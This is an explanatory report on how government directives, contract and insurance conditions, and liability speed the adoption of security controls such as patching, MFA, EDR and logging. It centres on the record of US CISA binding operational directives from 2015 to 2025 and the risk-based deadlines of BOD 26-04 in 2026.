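# How mandates, procurement rules, insurance conditions and liability speed the adoption of security measures

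## Why known defences spread slowly and what can speed them up

The adoption lag of a computer security defence is the time from when it becomes available to when most of the places that need it are using it. Even for ordinary defences, the lag runs to years. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, publishes a voluntary list of basic measures for power companies, hospitals, water utilities and other critical services. In the latest edition, *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025), CISA warned that many organisations still had no multi-factor login, no strong password management and no routine backups, none of which is new.

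A lever is an outside pressure that makes an organisation adopt a defence sooner than it otherwise would. Governments issue orders, and buyers put security conditions in contracts. Card networks and software platforms set terms for access, insurers ask about defences before they sell cover, and courts make somebody pay for harm. Each lever is best judged by how many months it takes off the lag in adoption and which part of the lag it shortens.

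### Four basic controls

Patching, which means installing a supplier's update to remove a software flaw, stops attackers who rely on flaws the supplier has already fixed. Exploited flaws are now the most common way for attackers to break in, though some had no update when attackers first used them. Verizon, the US telecoms company, traced 31% of the incidents in its 2026 breach report to exploited flaws and 13% to abused passwords, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found in its own investigations that exploited flaws accounted for 32% and stolen credentials for 9%, according to SecurityWeek's report on Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

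Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a hardware key. It stops an attacker who has guessed or bought a password, or tricked someone into revealing it. CISA ranks phishing-resistant methods as the strongest, followed by phone apps, with text messages as a last resort. Stolen passwords account for a low share of break-ins partly because of MFA, so the low share doesn't mean MFA is unnecessary.

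Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on computers and servers that records activity, flags attacks and lets defenders intervene. The White House (2021) definition also includes continuous monitoring and some automatic response. EDR targets intruders who have already got in. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days.

Security logging records logins, administrators' actions and network traffic, preferably in a central place that intruders cannot alter. Logs help defenders notice an attack and work out afterwards what the attacker touched, though they do not block it. CISA (2024) and its Australian and other partners stressed the value of logging against intruders who use a system's own tools, or malware that leaves no file on disk, because a conventional virus scan has little to find.

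How much these controls appear to help depends a good deal on what is measured. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents. Speed of patching was the second-best predictor of incidents, after the amount of equipment and services an organisation exposes to attack. MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole organisations, MFA had the weakest link with fewer claims of the eleven controls it tested, while endpoint monitoring and logging ranked third and fourth. Woods and Seymour suggest that inconsistent roll-out or more capable attackers may explain the difference.

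They also conclude that policies mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they selected studies of controls, not of mandates. But the concern behind it is reasonable. If a regulator asks only whether an organisation "has MFA", many organisations will say yes, including some where half the accounts can still be opened with just a password.

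### Why organisations put off a defence they know about

An organisation pays a known sum for a defence now, but the loss it would prevent may never come. CISA rates the cost of a programme for fixing known flaws as high, meaning more than 15% of an organisation's annual security budget, and the cost of MFA or logging as moderate, at 5% to 15%. To weigh the cost against the possible loss, a manager needs the probability of an attack and the size of the loss. Organisations often lack both figures, according to CyBOK (2024), a cyber security reference project with UK government funding. Without them, a manager can easily defend postponing the spending year after year.

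Other people also bear part of the loss. When a hospital's systems go down, it loses money and its patients go without treatment. *The economics of cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) gives the example of companies that connected industrial control systems to the internet. The companies made a measurable saving, while society took on most of the risk of a catastrophic failure. An organisation can calculate its own costs and benefits correctly and still buy too little security, because its accounts leave out much of the damage.

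Other delays come from the work of coordinating and installing patches, and have little to do with willingness to pay. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of meeting records from an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The agency's policy allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its installation, but 132 of 232 closed tasks ran late. Those delays had nine kinds of cause, which occurred 417 times in total. The most common, at 24.9%, was poor coordination, such as unanswered emails, approvals that had to pass through several teams, and hospitals that had not yet agreed to downtime. Over half the delays occurred during installation, which usually requires a server to restart.

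One task in those records was to replace obsolete versions of a web browser on some old servers. The plan allowed a week. It took eleven months, and six weeks after the price quote had gone to a team for approval, the staff were still trying to confirm that the team had approved it. (Two organisations that share a job probably have more trouble coordinating than most, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a company that patches its own machines.)

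Old systems are harder to patch because sometimes no update is available. *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination* (2021), an earlier paper on the same health agency, describes 2008-era servers for which Microsoft no longer issued security updates. Staff could not patch these servers until they had upgraded them or obtained extended support, and before upgrading they had to work out which medical services the change might break. Small organisations may also have nobody to do this work. CISA reports that large utilities and agencies have adopted its list of basic measures, while smaller bodies often struggle to put it into practice.

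These obstacles limit what legal and financial pressure can achieve. A fine makes waiting more expensive, and liability makes an organisation pay for some of the harm it causes others, but neither will create an update for a server from 2008 if none exists.

### Five levers and four questions

Economists tend to sort the remedies by kind. CyBOK, for instance, lists safety regulation before harm occurs, liability afterwards, certification, and information disclosure. For someone who wants a defence in place quickly, it is more practical to ask who a remedy binds, what triggers the duty, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who fail to comply.

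| Lever | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What happens to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Agencies or companies under the issuer's legal authority | The order's date, or a new entry on an official list | The issuing authority, from reports or its own scans | Pressure from above for agencies; fines for companies |
| Contract condition | Suppliers that want the contract | A bid or a renewal | The supplier itself, or an outside assessor | Loss of the business; legal action over false statements |
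| Private network or platform rule | Anyone who needs the network or platform | Joining, or a date the operator sets | An assessor, or the platform's own software | Fees, a larger share of fraud losses, or loss of access |
| Insurance condition | Organisations that want cover | An application or a yearly renewal | The insurer, by questionnaire and outside scan | A higher premium, no cover, or a dispute over a claim |
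| Liability or product law | Makers and sellers of products, or holders of other people's data | A sale, or an actual harm | A regulator beforehand, a court afterwards | A sales ban, a fine or damages |

The first column shows whom each lever reaches, which limits what it can achieve. An insurance condition doesn't affect an organisation that goes without insurance, and a contract condition only works if the buyer could do without the supplier. Product law binds only a few manufacturers, but a change one of them makes in the factory reaches every later customer. It doesn't change equipment already in service.

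How quickly a mandate, an insurance condition or the threat of liability leads firms and agencies to act depends largely on what triggers it. A government can order its own agencies to act immediately, whereas an insurer normally has to wait until a policy is renewed. Liability is slower still because someone has to suffer harm, sue and win, which can take years. It works sooner only if other firms expect the case and act before it is decided.

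In practice, levers differ most in how compliance is checked. Attestation, a signed statement by an organisation that it meets a requirement, is cheaper than independent assessment, in which someone outside the organisation checks. Both carry a risk of paper compliance, where an organisation meets a rule's documentary requirements without having the security the rule was meant to produce. A platform can avoid much of this risk by enforcing a requirement in its software. If it refuses every login that lacks a second factor, the refusal serves as both the check and the penalty, without any paperwork.

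### The stages of adoption lag

Under a rule, adoption lag breaks into four stages, each with a start and an end that someone can date.

1. **Making the rule** runs from the moment the defence is available to the day somebody issues the rule. It includes the years in which nobody was trying.
2. **Lead time** runs from the rule's issue to the day it takes effect.
3. **Doing the work** runs from there until a typical organisation has the defence in place. CISA gives rough durations: 4 to 8 months for MFA or logging, and close to a year or longer for a working programme to fix known flaws. (A single update, once such a programme exists, should take days or weeks.)
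4. **The slow tail** runs from the typical organisation's finish until "most" organisations have finished.

The calculation needs a number for "most". If it means half, the tail drops out, but if it means 90%, the tail may well be the longest stage after the making of the rule. The stages can also overlap, since a sensible organisation starts work during the lead time. Some rules avoid repeating the making stage by referring to a list that can be updated, such as CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Such a rule is made once, and each new flaw then needs only a new entry.

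Suppose a country has 1,000 water utilities, all of which need MFA on remote logins, and "most" means 900 of them. The regulator takes three years to issue a rule and allows a year of lead time, during which no utility does anything. Version A of the rule has no penalty, while version B adds a stiff fine for any utility that could comply and has not.

| Stage (invented figures, in months) | Version A | Version B |
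|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | 36 | 36 |
| Lead time | 12 | 12 |
| Doing the work, until 500 have finished | 6 | 2 |
| Slow tail, from 500 to 900 | 24 | 27 |
| Total adoption lag | 78 | 77 |

With the fine, the typical utility finishes in a third of the time. But the fine has little effect on the slow utilities, because they were waiting for new control equipment. The 900th utility still takes six and a half years to finish, only one month less than it would have taken without the fine. Issuing the same rule a year sooner, with no fine, would have saved twelve months. A loan scheme for equipment would have done the same if it brought the last few hundred utilities forward by a year.

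### What counts as evidence that a lever worked

Adoption usually rises after a rule, but it was often rising already because prices fall, suppliers change their default settings and a neighbour gets attacked. Measuring a rule's effect therefore first requires a comparison group of similar organisations that the rule did not bind or, failing that, a trend from well before anyone announced the rule. Suppose, to continue the invented case, that utilities in a neighbouring country with no rule reached 90% in month 84. By that comparison, version B saved seven months.

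The two groups also have to be alike in other respects, and in this field they often are not. Woods and Seymour cite a finding that, among ransomware victims, 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without. MFA does not help a firm restore its files, so the likely explanation is that organisations which adopt it are better run in general and have better means of recovery. Comparisons of insured firms with uninsured ones, or of certified suppliers with the rest, have the same problem. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, which is a real weakness, though Woods and Seymour argue, sensibly, that a correlation deserves more trust when there is also a technical reason to expect it.

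Evidence of adoption also needs to come from a source other than the organisation being judged, because an organisation that faces a fine or a lost contract has a reason to overstate its security in a questionnaire. Outside scans avoid this problem, but they cover only equipment that faces the internet. A scan can detect an unpatched web server but not whether staff laptops have EDR, so an assessor has to inspect some controls in person.

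CISA's evaluation of its voluntary goals meets one of these standards but misses another. CISA scanned 7,791 organisations and found fewer known exploited flaws than before, ExecutiveGov reported. The measurement was external and covered many organisations, but all of them had enrolled in CISA's own scanning service, which would itself prompt them to fix flaws. Without a similar group outside the service, we cannot tell how much of the improvement the goals caused.

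Finally, any measure of adoption needs to count the organisations that never complied, because averages hide them. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. That median presumably covers only completed fixes, since about three quarters of the flaws were not fully fixed. A survival curve includes the unfinished ones by plotting the share of flaws still open against time. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents the data this way. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells tools for fixing such flaws and supplied Verizon with more than a billion remediation records.

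A count of adoption should include organisations that the requirement no longer covers, such as a supplier that stopped bidding for government work or a firm that dropped its insurance when the insurer's questions got harder. Their departure raises the compliance rate, but their systems are as exposed as before.

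## Ordering government agencies to patch by a deadline: the record from 2015 to 2025

Since 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used binding operational directives (BODs) to require federal civilian agencies to fix security weaknesses, usually by a deadline. DHS can also scan the agencies' internet-facing systems itself, so for some directives there are measurements that do not rely on the agencies' own reports.

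### Who can issue a directive, and who can enforce one

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue directives to federal agencies. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2018) defines a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" that protects federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The Secretary issues directives in consultation with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. OMB's director can revise or repeal a directive that conflicts with OMB policy. Directives do not apply to national security systems or to the more sensitive systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

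CISA, which is part of DHS, runs the process. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described its five steps in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020):

1. CISA picks a problem, often from its scans or technical assessments, consults other agencies and decides whether a directive is the right remedy.
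2. Staff draft the order, sometimes try it out at a few agencies, circulate it for comment and send it to CISA's director to sign.
3. CISA emails and telephones the affected agencies within 24 hours of the signature.
4. Agencies do the work and report on it. CISA scans what it can, sends out scorecards and decides whether to take a slow agency's case to its senior officials.
5. CISA closes the directive after confirming that every agency has finished, or when a law or a new directive takes its place.

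These steps can go quickly. On 30 August 2016 a DHS centre published a report on hacking tools aimed at firewalls and similar network equipment. Four weeks later DHS issued BOD 16-02, which gave agencies 45 days to protect those devices, so the deadline fell about ten weeks after the report. But this speed left little time for consultation. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal security standards, told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one or two weeks before issuing a directive and did not always adopt their technical comments.

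DHS cannot fine an agency that misses a deadline. FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) reports that Jeanette Manfra, then a senior CISA official, said this and added that CISA was not going to kick an agency off the internet. Ari Schwartz, who worked at the National Security Council when Congress was writing the law, told FCW that policymakers had considered penalties and concluded that most would backfire. OMB could cut a slow agency's budget, but the agency would then have less money to replace its old equipment. Giving the agency more money would reward it for the delay.

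CISA therefore relies on scorecards, reports to OMB and Congress, and pressure from an agency's own leaders. DHS officials told GAO that they had taken a case to an agency's chief information officer or higher only 22 times since 2015. That is few for 99 agencies that, FCW reported, routinely missed deadlines. Manfra thought the order also helped security managers who needed support, because they could show it to their agency's leaders. If so, it would help with slow approvals like those that delayed patches at the Australian health agency.

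### Thirty days for critical flaws

In May 2015 DHS issued BOD 15-01, which gave agencies 30 days to fix each critical flaw that its scans found on their internet-facing systems. Agencies previously had no deadline for fixing critical flaws, which an attacker can typically exploit remotely, fairly easily and without valid login details. An agency that could not meet the deadline had to explain why and report monthly until it finished. DHS repeated its scans every week, so it could check the fixes itself. GAO published four years of results.

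| Year under BOD 15-01 (from 21 May) | Fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Mean days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time, or 69%. The mean fell even more steeply than the median between the first year and the third, which suggests that agencies were clearing very old flaws as well as fixing new ones faster. DHS attributed the improvement partly to its clear expectations and timeline. That is plausible, but the figures start on the day of the directive, so we cannot tell whether agencies were already getting faster.

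DHS blamed the fourth-year decline on the 35-day partial government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019, when many of the people who fix flaws were on forced leave. The shutdown probably explains much of the decline but is unlikely to explain all of it. If agencies had missed the deadline for every flaw found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, and kept up their 85% rate for the rest of the year, the annual figure would have been about 70%, assuming flaws arrived evenly. The actual figure was 61%. Either an unusual number of flaws turned up in those weeks, or the backlog slowed staff after they returned, or agencies were missing more deadlines for some other reason.

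### Email and web security

DHS's *BOD 18-01*, issued in October 2017, covered mail and web server settings. Its main email requirement was DMARC, a published record of how other mail servers should handle messages that claim to come from a domain but fail authentication. The domain's owner can ask them to take no special action, put the message in the junk folder, or reject it. Agencies had 90 days to publish a DMARC record and a year to set it to "reject". They had 120 days to put all their public websites on HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a site and its visitor.

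Agari, an email security company, found that about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC record when DHS announced the directive, and fewer than 10% had one set to reject. A year later the figures were 85% and 74%, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01* (2018). Many agencies acted before the first deadline in January. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* reported that adoption, as measured by Agari, had reached 34% in November and 47% in December.

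Other companies reported lower compliance in October 2018. Proofpoint's figure was a little over 60%, according to UPI (2018), and Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018) gave 57%. All three companies sell email protection, and they used different lists of domains. Valimail tracked 1,315 and Agari 1,144. Agari's list included 65 domains of the Defense Department and intelligence bodies, which are largely exempt. None of the 65 had a reject setting, and leaving them out raises Agari's figure from 74% to 79%.

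Even 57% is more than five times Agari's starting point. Some of the rise may have happened without the order. The Internet Society (2017) found that the number of leading federal sites with valid DMARC records nearly doubled between May and October 2017, although its October count came two weeks after the directive, so some of that increase may also have been a response to it. But adoption across a sector rarely rises from under 10% to well over half in twelve months on its own. Of the directives issued up to 2025, this one is the most likely to have caused the adoption that followed it.

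The claim is much weaker for HTTPS. OMB had already required HTTPS on federal websites in 2015, and DHS credited that policy with putting the government ahead of the private sector. The Internet Society found that HTTPS use among the leading federal sites was approaching 100% by October 2017, so the directive could do little to increase it there. The directive did go further than the 2015 policy by requiring agencies to switch off several obsolete forms of encryption.

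By May 2019, agencies had met each email and web requirement on between 83% and 99% of their domains. Yet only six of the 83 agencies that GAO analysed had met every requirement on every domain. That number was unchanged from seven months earlier, because three agencies had reached full compliance and three had dropped out of it. An agency with many domains can comply on most of them and still be unlikely to comply on all. If an agency has 50 domains, and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all 50 comply is about 8%. One agency had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. Agencies also keep adding new sites, and a single badly configured one can put a compliant agency back out of compliance.

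Suppliers were another obstacle. More than 50 agencies used email providers that did not let them switch off 3DES, one of the obsolete encryption methods. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline. Officials at the General Services Administration, which arranges technology contracts for other agencies, told GAO that CISA had not consulted them about supplier problems before DHS issued the directive. Consulting them in step 2 might have revealed the 3DES problem.

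### Late finishes and unchecked reports

Some directives demanded much more work than their deadlines allowed. BOD 16-02 gave agencies 45 days to deal with affected network devices, but six months after it was issued they had finished only about half. In October 2018, nearly two years after the deadline, CISA reported that the work was complete, with more than 11,000 devices secured. Many of the devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and others ran essential services.

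Agencies, by contrast, carried out BOD 17-01 almost on schedule, which was easy because few of them used the banned products. The September 2017 directive required agencies to identify products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and to start removing them within 90 days. Ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample reported that they had none. The other two had removed theirs by early December, and by April 2018 all agencies had reported that they had none left.

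BOD 18-02, which covers the government's most important systems, gave agencies 30 days to fix major or critical weaknesses found by DHS assessors. The assessors found 196 such weaknesses over two years, and agencies missed the deadline for 160 of them. Some fixes required redesigning the network, and one agency expected its repair to take more than a year. DHS also fell behind, completing 73 of the 142 assessments it was supposed to carry out in the 2019 financial year.

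Late completion is easier to detect than a false report of completion. For three of the five directives that GAO examined, CISA accepted agencies' reports without checking them, mostly because its scans could not detect equipment inside their networks. On BOD 16-02, two of the 12 agencies GAO sampled could not show that they had done the work, although DHS had reported that every agency had finished. The sample was small and included only agencies that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity, so the true share could be higher or lower than one in six. But Manfra had already told FCW that agencies' reports were often hard to rely on once DHS did its own assessment.

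CISA responded by planning to check such claims through CyberStat reviews, meetings where OMB and DHS examine an agency's security, according to FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020). In April 2021, CISA added selective, risk-based checks to its process for all directives, and GAO marked its own recommendation as implemented.

### From severe flaws to exploited ones

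In April 2019 DHS replaced BOD 15-01 with BOD 19-02, which halved the limit for critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for "high" flaws, the next grade down. In the best years under the old directive, agencies had taken a median of six days to fix a critical flaw, so the shorter limit mattered mainly for the slow cases. DHS also began notifying agencies of new critical and high flaws daily instead of weekly, which could let them start work several days sooner.

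Both directives set their deadlines by severity, which is an imperfect guide to what attackers will do. Attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, and they sometimes combine several lower-rated flaws to break in. BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, therefore created the KEV catalogue and tied the deadline to exploitation. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear way to fix it. CISA says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of learning of such evidence.

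The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw, or six months if its identification number dated from before 2021, though CISA could set another date. In practice, three weeks became the usual limit from about spring 2022, as Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, found. (CISA's next major patching order, BOD 26-04, came in June 2026, according to the law firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).)

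BOD 22-01 also covered more systems than the earlier patching directives, extending to those deep inside an agency's network and those that contractors ran for it. CISA granted no waivers. If an agency could not update a device in time, it had to isolate the device or take it off the network. This requirement also dealt with old servers for which no update exists, though at high expense.

Agencies that patch by the deadline can still be attacked before they do. According to CISA, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. A flaw joins the catalogue only after somebody has exploited it, so the deadline cannot prevent the first attacks, but it limits how long other agencies remain open to the same attack.

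An agency also has to know which devices it owns. BOD 23-01, which CISA issued in October 2022, required agencies from April 2023 to search their networks automatically for devices every seven days and check those devices for flaws every 14 days. They then had to start feeding the results into a central dashboard within 72 hours. This partly addressed the problem GAO had found, because CISA could now receive automatically generated data from inside networks that its own scans could not reach. But the agencies still ran the tools, and a device the search missed would not appear in the data.

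### Agencies compared with organisations under no order

In 2023 CISA published figures that set agencies beside organisations that the directives do not bind. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, reported that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws since November 2021. The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at the agencies. Among state and local governments and critical infrastructure bodies enrolled in CISA's scanning service, it had fallen by 31%. (They gave the deadlines as 15 days for internet-facing flaws and 25 days for the rest, which does not match the text of the directive.)

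The second group is a useful comparison because it had access to the same public catalogue and to regular scans, but had no legal duty to patch. The first group improved more, and the gap is large enough to count as evidence that the order had some effect.

The comparison does not show how much the order helped, because both figures are relative falls and CISA did not publish the starting levels. If, hypothetically, agencies began with 50% of listed flaws open for 45 days or more and the other bodies began with 20%, a 72% fall would take the agencies to 14% and a 31% fall would take the others to just under 14%. In that case, the order would have helped agencies catch up with the other bodies, not pull far ahead of them.

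The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the directive. Agencies had central dashboards that flagged listed flaws, and in 2021 the White House had ordered them to improve their security in other ways, including MFA and logging. Organizations in the comparison group had volunteered for scanning, so they were probably keener on security than most similar organizations. The agencies' figures may also include internal systems, which outside scans of the comparison group would miss.

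Edwards, who works for Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, made a broader comparison using its 2023 scans of 1.4 million organisations. The scans covered only flaws that Bitsight could see from outside without attacking the system. They could detect 7,772 different flaws, including 195 in the KEV catalogue, or about a fifth of the catalogue. About 35% of the organisations had at least one KEV-listed flaw during the year.

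Edwards estimated survival curves, which count each unfixed flaw for as long as it is under observation. Suppose 100 flaws are open and organisations fix 20 in the first month, so 80% survive. Ten others then drop out of the data for unrelated reasons. If organisations fix seven of the remaining 70 in the second month, 90% of those survive, and the estimated share still open after two months is 80% × 90%, or 72%.

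On these curves, organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. They fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Both results cover all organisations together, and the vast majority did not have to meet the deadline.

The 40% figure is probably somewhat too low. Bitsight did not start looking for one Microsoft Exchange flaw until September 2023, long after the patch came out. By then, most of the servers still vulnerable probably belonged to people who had forgotten about them, and no organisation in the data fixed the flaw on time.

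On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%, a difference of 19.4 points, or about 57% in relative terms. Agencies still missed the deadline on about 46% of these critical flaws.

The relative figure makes the effect sound larger than it is. A 63% advantage and a 15-point gap fit a typical case in which other organisations fix about 24% of flaws on time and agencies about 39%, so by this measure agencies still missed most of their deadlines. The overall rate of 40% is higher than these figures suggest because it gives more weight to flaws that Bitsight detected often.

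### How much of the difference the order caused

The gap between 174 and 621 days is between listed and unlisted flaws, not between two sets of organisations, so it does not by itself show that the directive sped up patching. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the study had the top severity rating, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones, and organisations tend to fix severe flaws first whether or not CISA lists them. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, the advantage shrank. Organisations fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast if they were in the catalogue and high-severity flaws 1.8 times as fast, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws.

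Some of what remains is probably a response to the attacks themselves. Security companies and the press are likely to warn about listed flaws too. Organisations fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times as fast when ransomware gangs were known to use them. CISA did not publish its ransomware labels until October 2023, so for most of the study period organisations must have been reacting to something else.

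The comparison between agencies and other organisations is better evidence, because it involves the same flaws and dates. But agencies differ from most organisations in other ways that may speed patching. Edwards found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster, and many federal departments are very large. Agencies had also been under patching orders since 2015 and had received years of DHS scans and reports. Being part of government does not seem to explain the gap, because the wider government category, which includes state and local bodies, was among the slowest to fix listed flaws. The 15-point gap probably overstates what the legal duty added on its own, since some of it must come from size, money and experience.

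Medium-severity flaws would allow a cleaner test of whether the order to fix catalogued flaws speeds up patching. BOD 19-02 sets no deadline for them, so agencies must fix one quickly only after CISA adds it to the catalogue. If agencies fix listed medium-severity flaws much faster than unlisted ones, while other organisations fix both at about the same speed, the order is the likely reason. Edwards compared agencies with other organisations only on listed flaws, but Bitsight's scans should contain most of the data for this test.

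## The three-day patch rule of June 2026

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued BOD 26-04, which gives federal civilian agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws but lets them leave the least dangerous until the next system upgrade. It replaced BOD 19-02, which set deadlines by severity for internet-facing systems, and BOD 22-01, which set them for flaws in the KEV catalogue. Under those two orders agencies usually had two weeks to a month to fix a flaw.

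CISA justifies the shorter deadlines largely by the threat of AI-assisted attacks. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' "use of AI may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that defenders cannot take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously.

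In April the AI company Anthropic had already reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* (2026). But even before attackers had such models, they were using half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure, by CISA's own figures from 2021, so a shorter patching deadline was arguably overdue anyway.

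The full rule takes effect 180 days after the directive was issued. Agencies had to revise their written policies immediately, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Those policies had to support continuous remediation by 7 August 2026, and agencies must start meeting the new timelines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services. But on 11 June, the day after it issued the directive, CISA gave agencies three days to fix a newly listed flaw, as BOD 22-01 had already allowed it to do case by case.

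### Four questions that set the deadline

An agency works out its deadline from four yes-or-no questions about the flaw and the system it affects. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them roughly as follows:

1. Exposure: can people whom the agency has not authenticated or does not trust reach the system over a public network, such as the internet?
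2. KEV status: is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Automation: can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
4. Impact: would a successful attack give total control of the vulnerable software, or reveal everything on the system? Anything less counts as partial.

Agencies must judge exposure themselves because it depends on their network setup. CISA publishes the other answers for each flaw. The answers combine into 16 cases, which fit in a small grid. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

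| | Listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Unlisted, exposed | Unlisted, not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 3 days + check | 3 days | 60 days |
| Automatable, partial control | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not automatable, total control | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Not automatable, partial control | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days | Next upgrade |

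Any three "yes" answers lead to a three-day deadline. A listed flaw never gets more than 14 days. A flaw that would give an attacker total control of a server can still wait for the next upgrade if it is unlisted, unexposed and hard to exploit automatically. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells scanning tools, is slightly wrong to describe this last tier as covering flaws that meet none of the four criteria, because it also includes flaws that meet only the total-control criterion.

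The clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a system and records it in the central dashboard, whichever comes first. Weekends count toward the deadline. Taking a system off the internet may extend the deadline, and a new KEV listing may shorten it.

### Two flaws worked through

Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between mobile devices and an organisation's internal systems. In June 2026 Ivanti disclosed a flaw that let remote attackers run commands with full administrator rights, without logging in, on exposed gateways in certain configurations, according to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*.

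Suppose an agency has one of these gateways facing the internet, so the system is exposed. CISA listed the flaw on 11 June. Attackers can probably automate the attack, because they need neither a password nor any help from a user, and a successful attack gives them total control. All four answers are "yes", so the agency has three days to patch and must check for a break-in. Disconnecting the gateway from the internet would not extend the deadline, because the other three answers would still be "yes".

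Now suppose there is a flaw in a personnel database that only the agency's own staff can reach. Nobody is known to have exploited it, so it is unlisted. An attacker would need a working staff login and would have to trick an administrator into opening a particular report, which is hard to automate reliably. If the trick worked, the attacker would control the server and could read every personnel file. The answers are "no" to exposure, listing and automation, and "total" for impact. The agency can leave the flaw unpatched until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, even if that is years away.

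That answer could change. The agency would have 60 days if somebody found a way to automate the attack, 14 days if CISA listed the flaw because of an attack elsewhere, and three days, with a check, if both happened. The agency therefore has to keep track of flaws it has put off fixing, because an outside event can suddenly make one urgent.

The check is a substantial job too. CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises, recommends a timetable that starts when a flaw joins the catalogue:

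- Within 2 hours, staff work out which systems are affected and call in the response team.
- Between 2 and 24 hours, they copy evidence from memory and then install the patch.
- Between 6 and 24 hours, they begin to contain the affected systems.
- Between 24 and 48 hours, they look for signs of unauthorised access.
- Between 48 and 72 hours, they write a report and recommend next steps.

Evidence collection has to come before patching because installing a server patch usually requires a restart, which erases anything held only in memory. The check also addresses a weakness in the older patching orders, since an update fixes the vulnerability but does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

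### The first deadlines

CISA added five flaws to the catalogue between 11 and 16 June. As the newsletter ENKVA noted, four of them were reachable from the internet and could be exploited without logging in, and agencies had three days to fix each one. These four affected Ivanti Sentry, Oracle PeopleSoft, a LiteSpeed plugin and a Joomla content editor. The fifth, in a Cisco network manager, required an attacker to log in first, and agencies had two weeks to fix it. CISA added the Ivanti flaw on a Thursday and required a fix by Sunday, so an agency whose patching team works Monday to Friday had at most two working days.

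A much bigger test came in October with two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let attackers run code remotely without logging in (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). They caused alarm around the world on 20 October. CISA published an advisory the next day, listed the flaws on the evening of 26 October and told agencies to patch by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). Anyone who couldn't update at once was to take the system offline.

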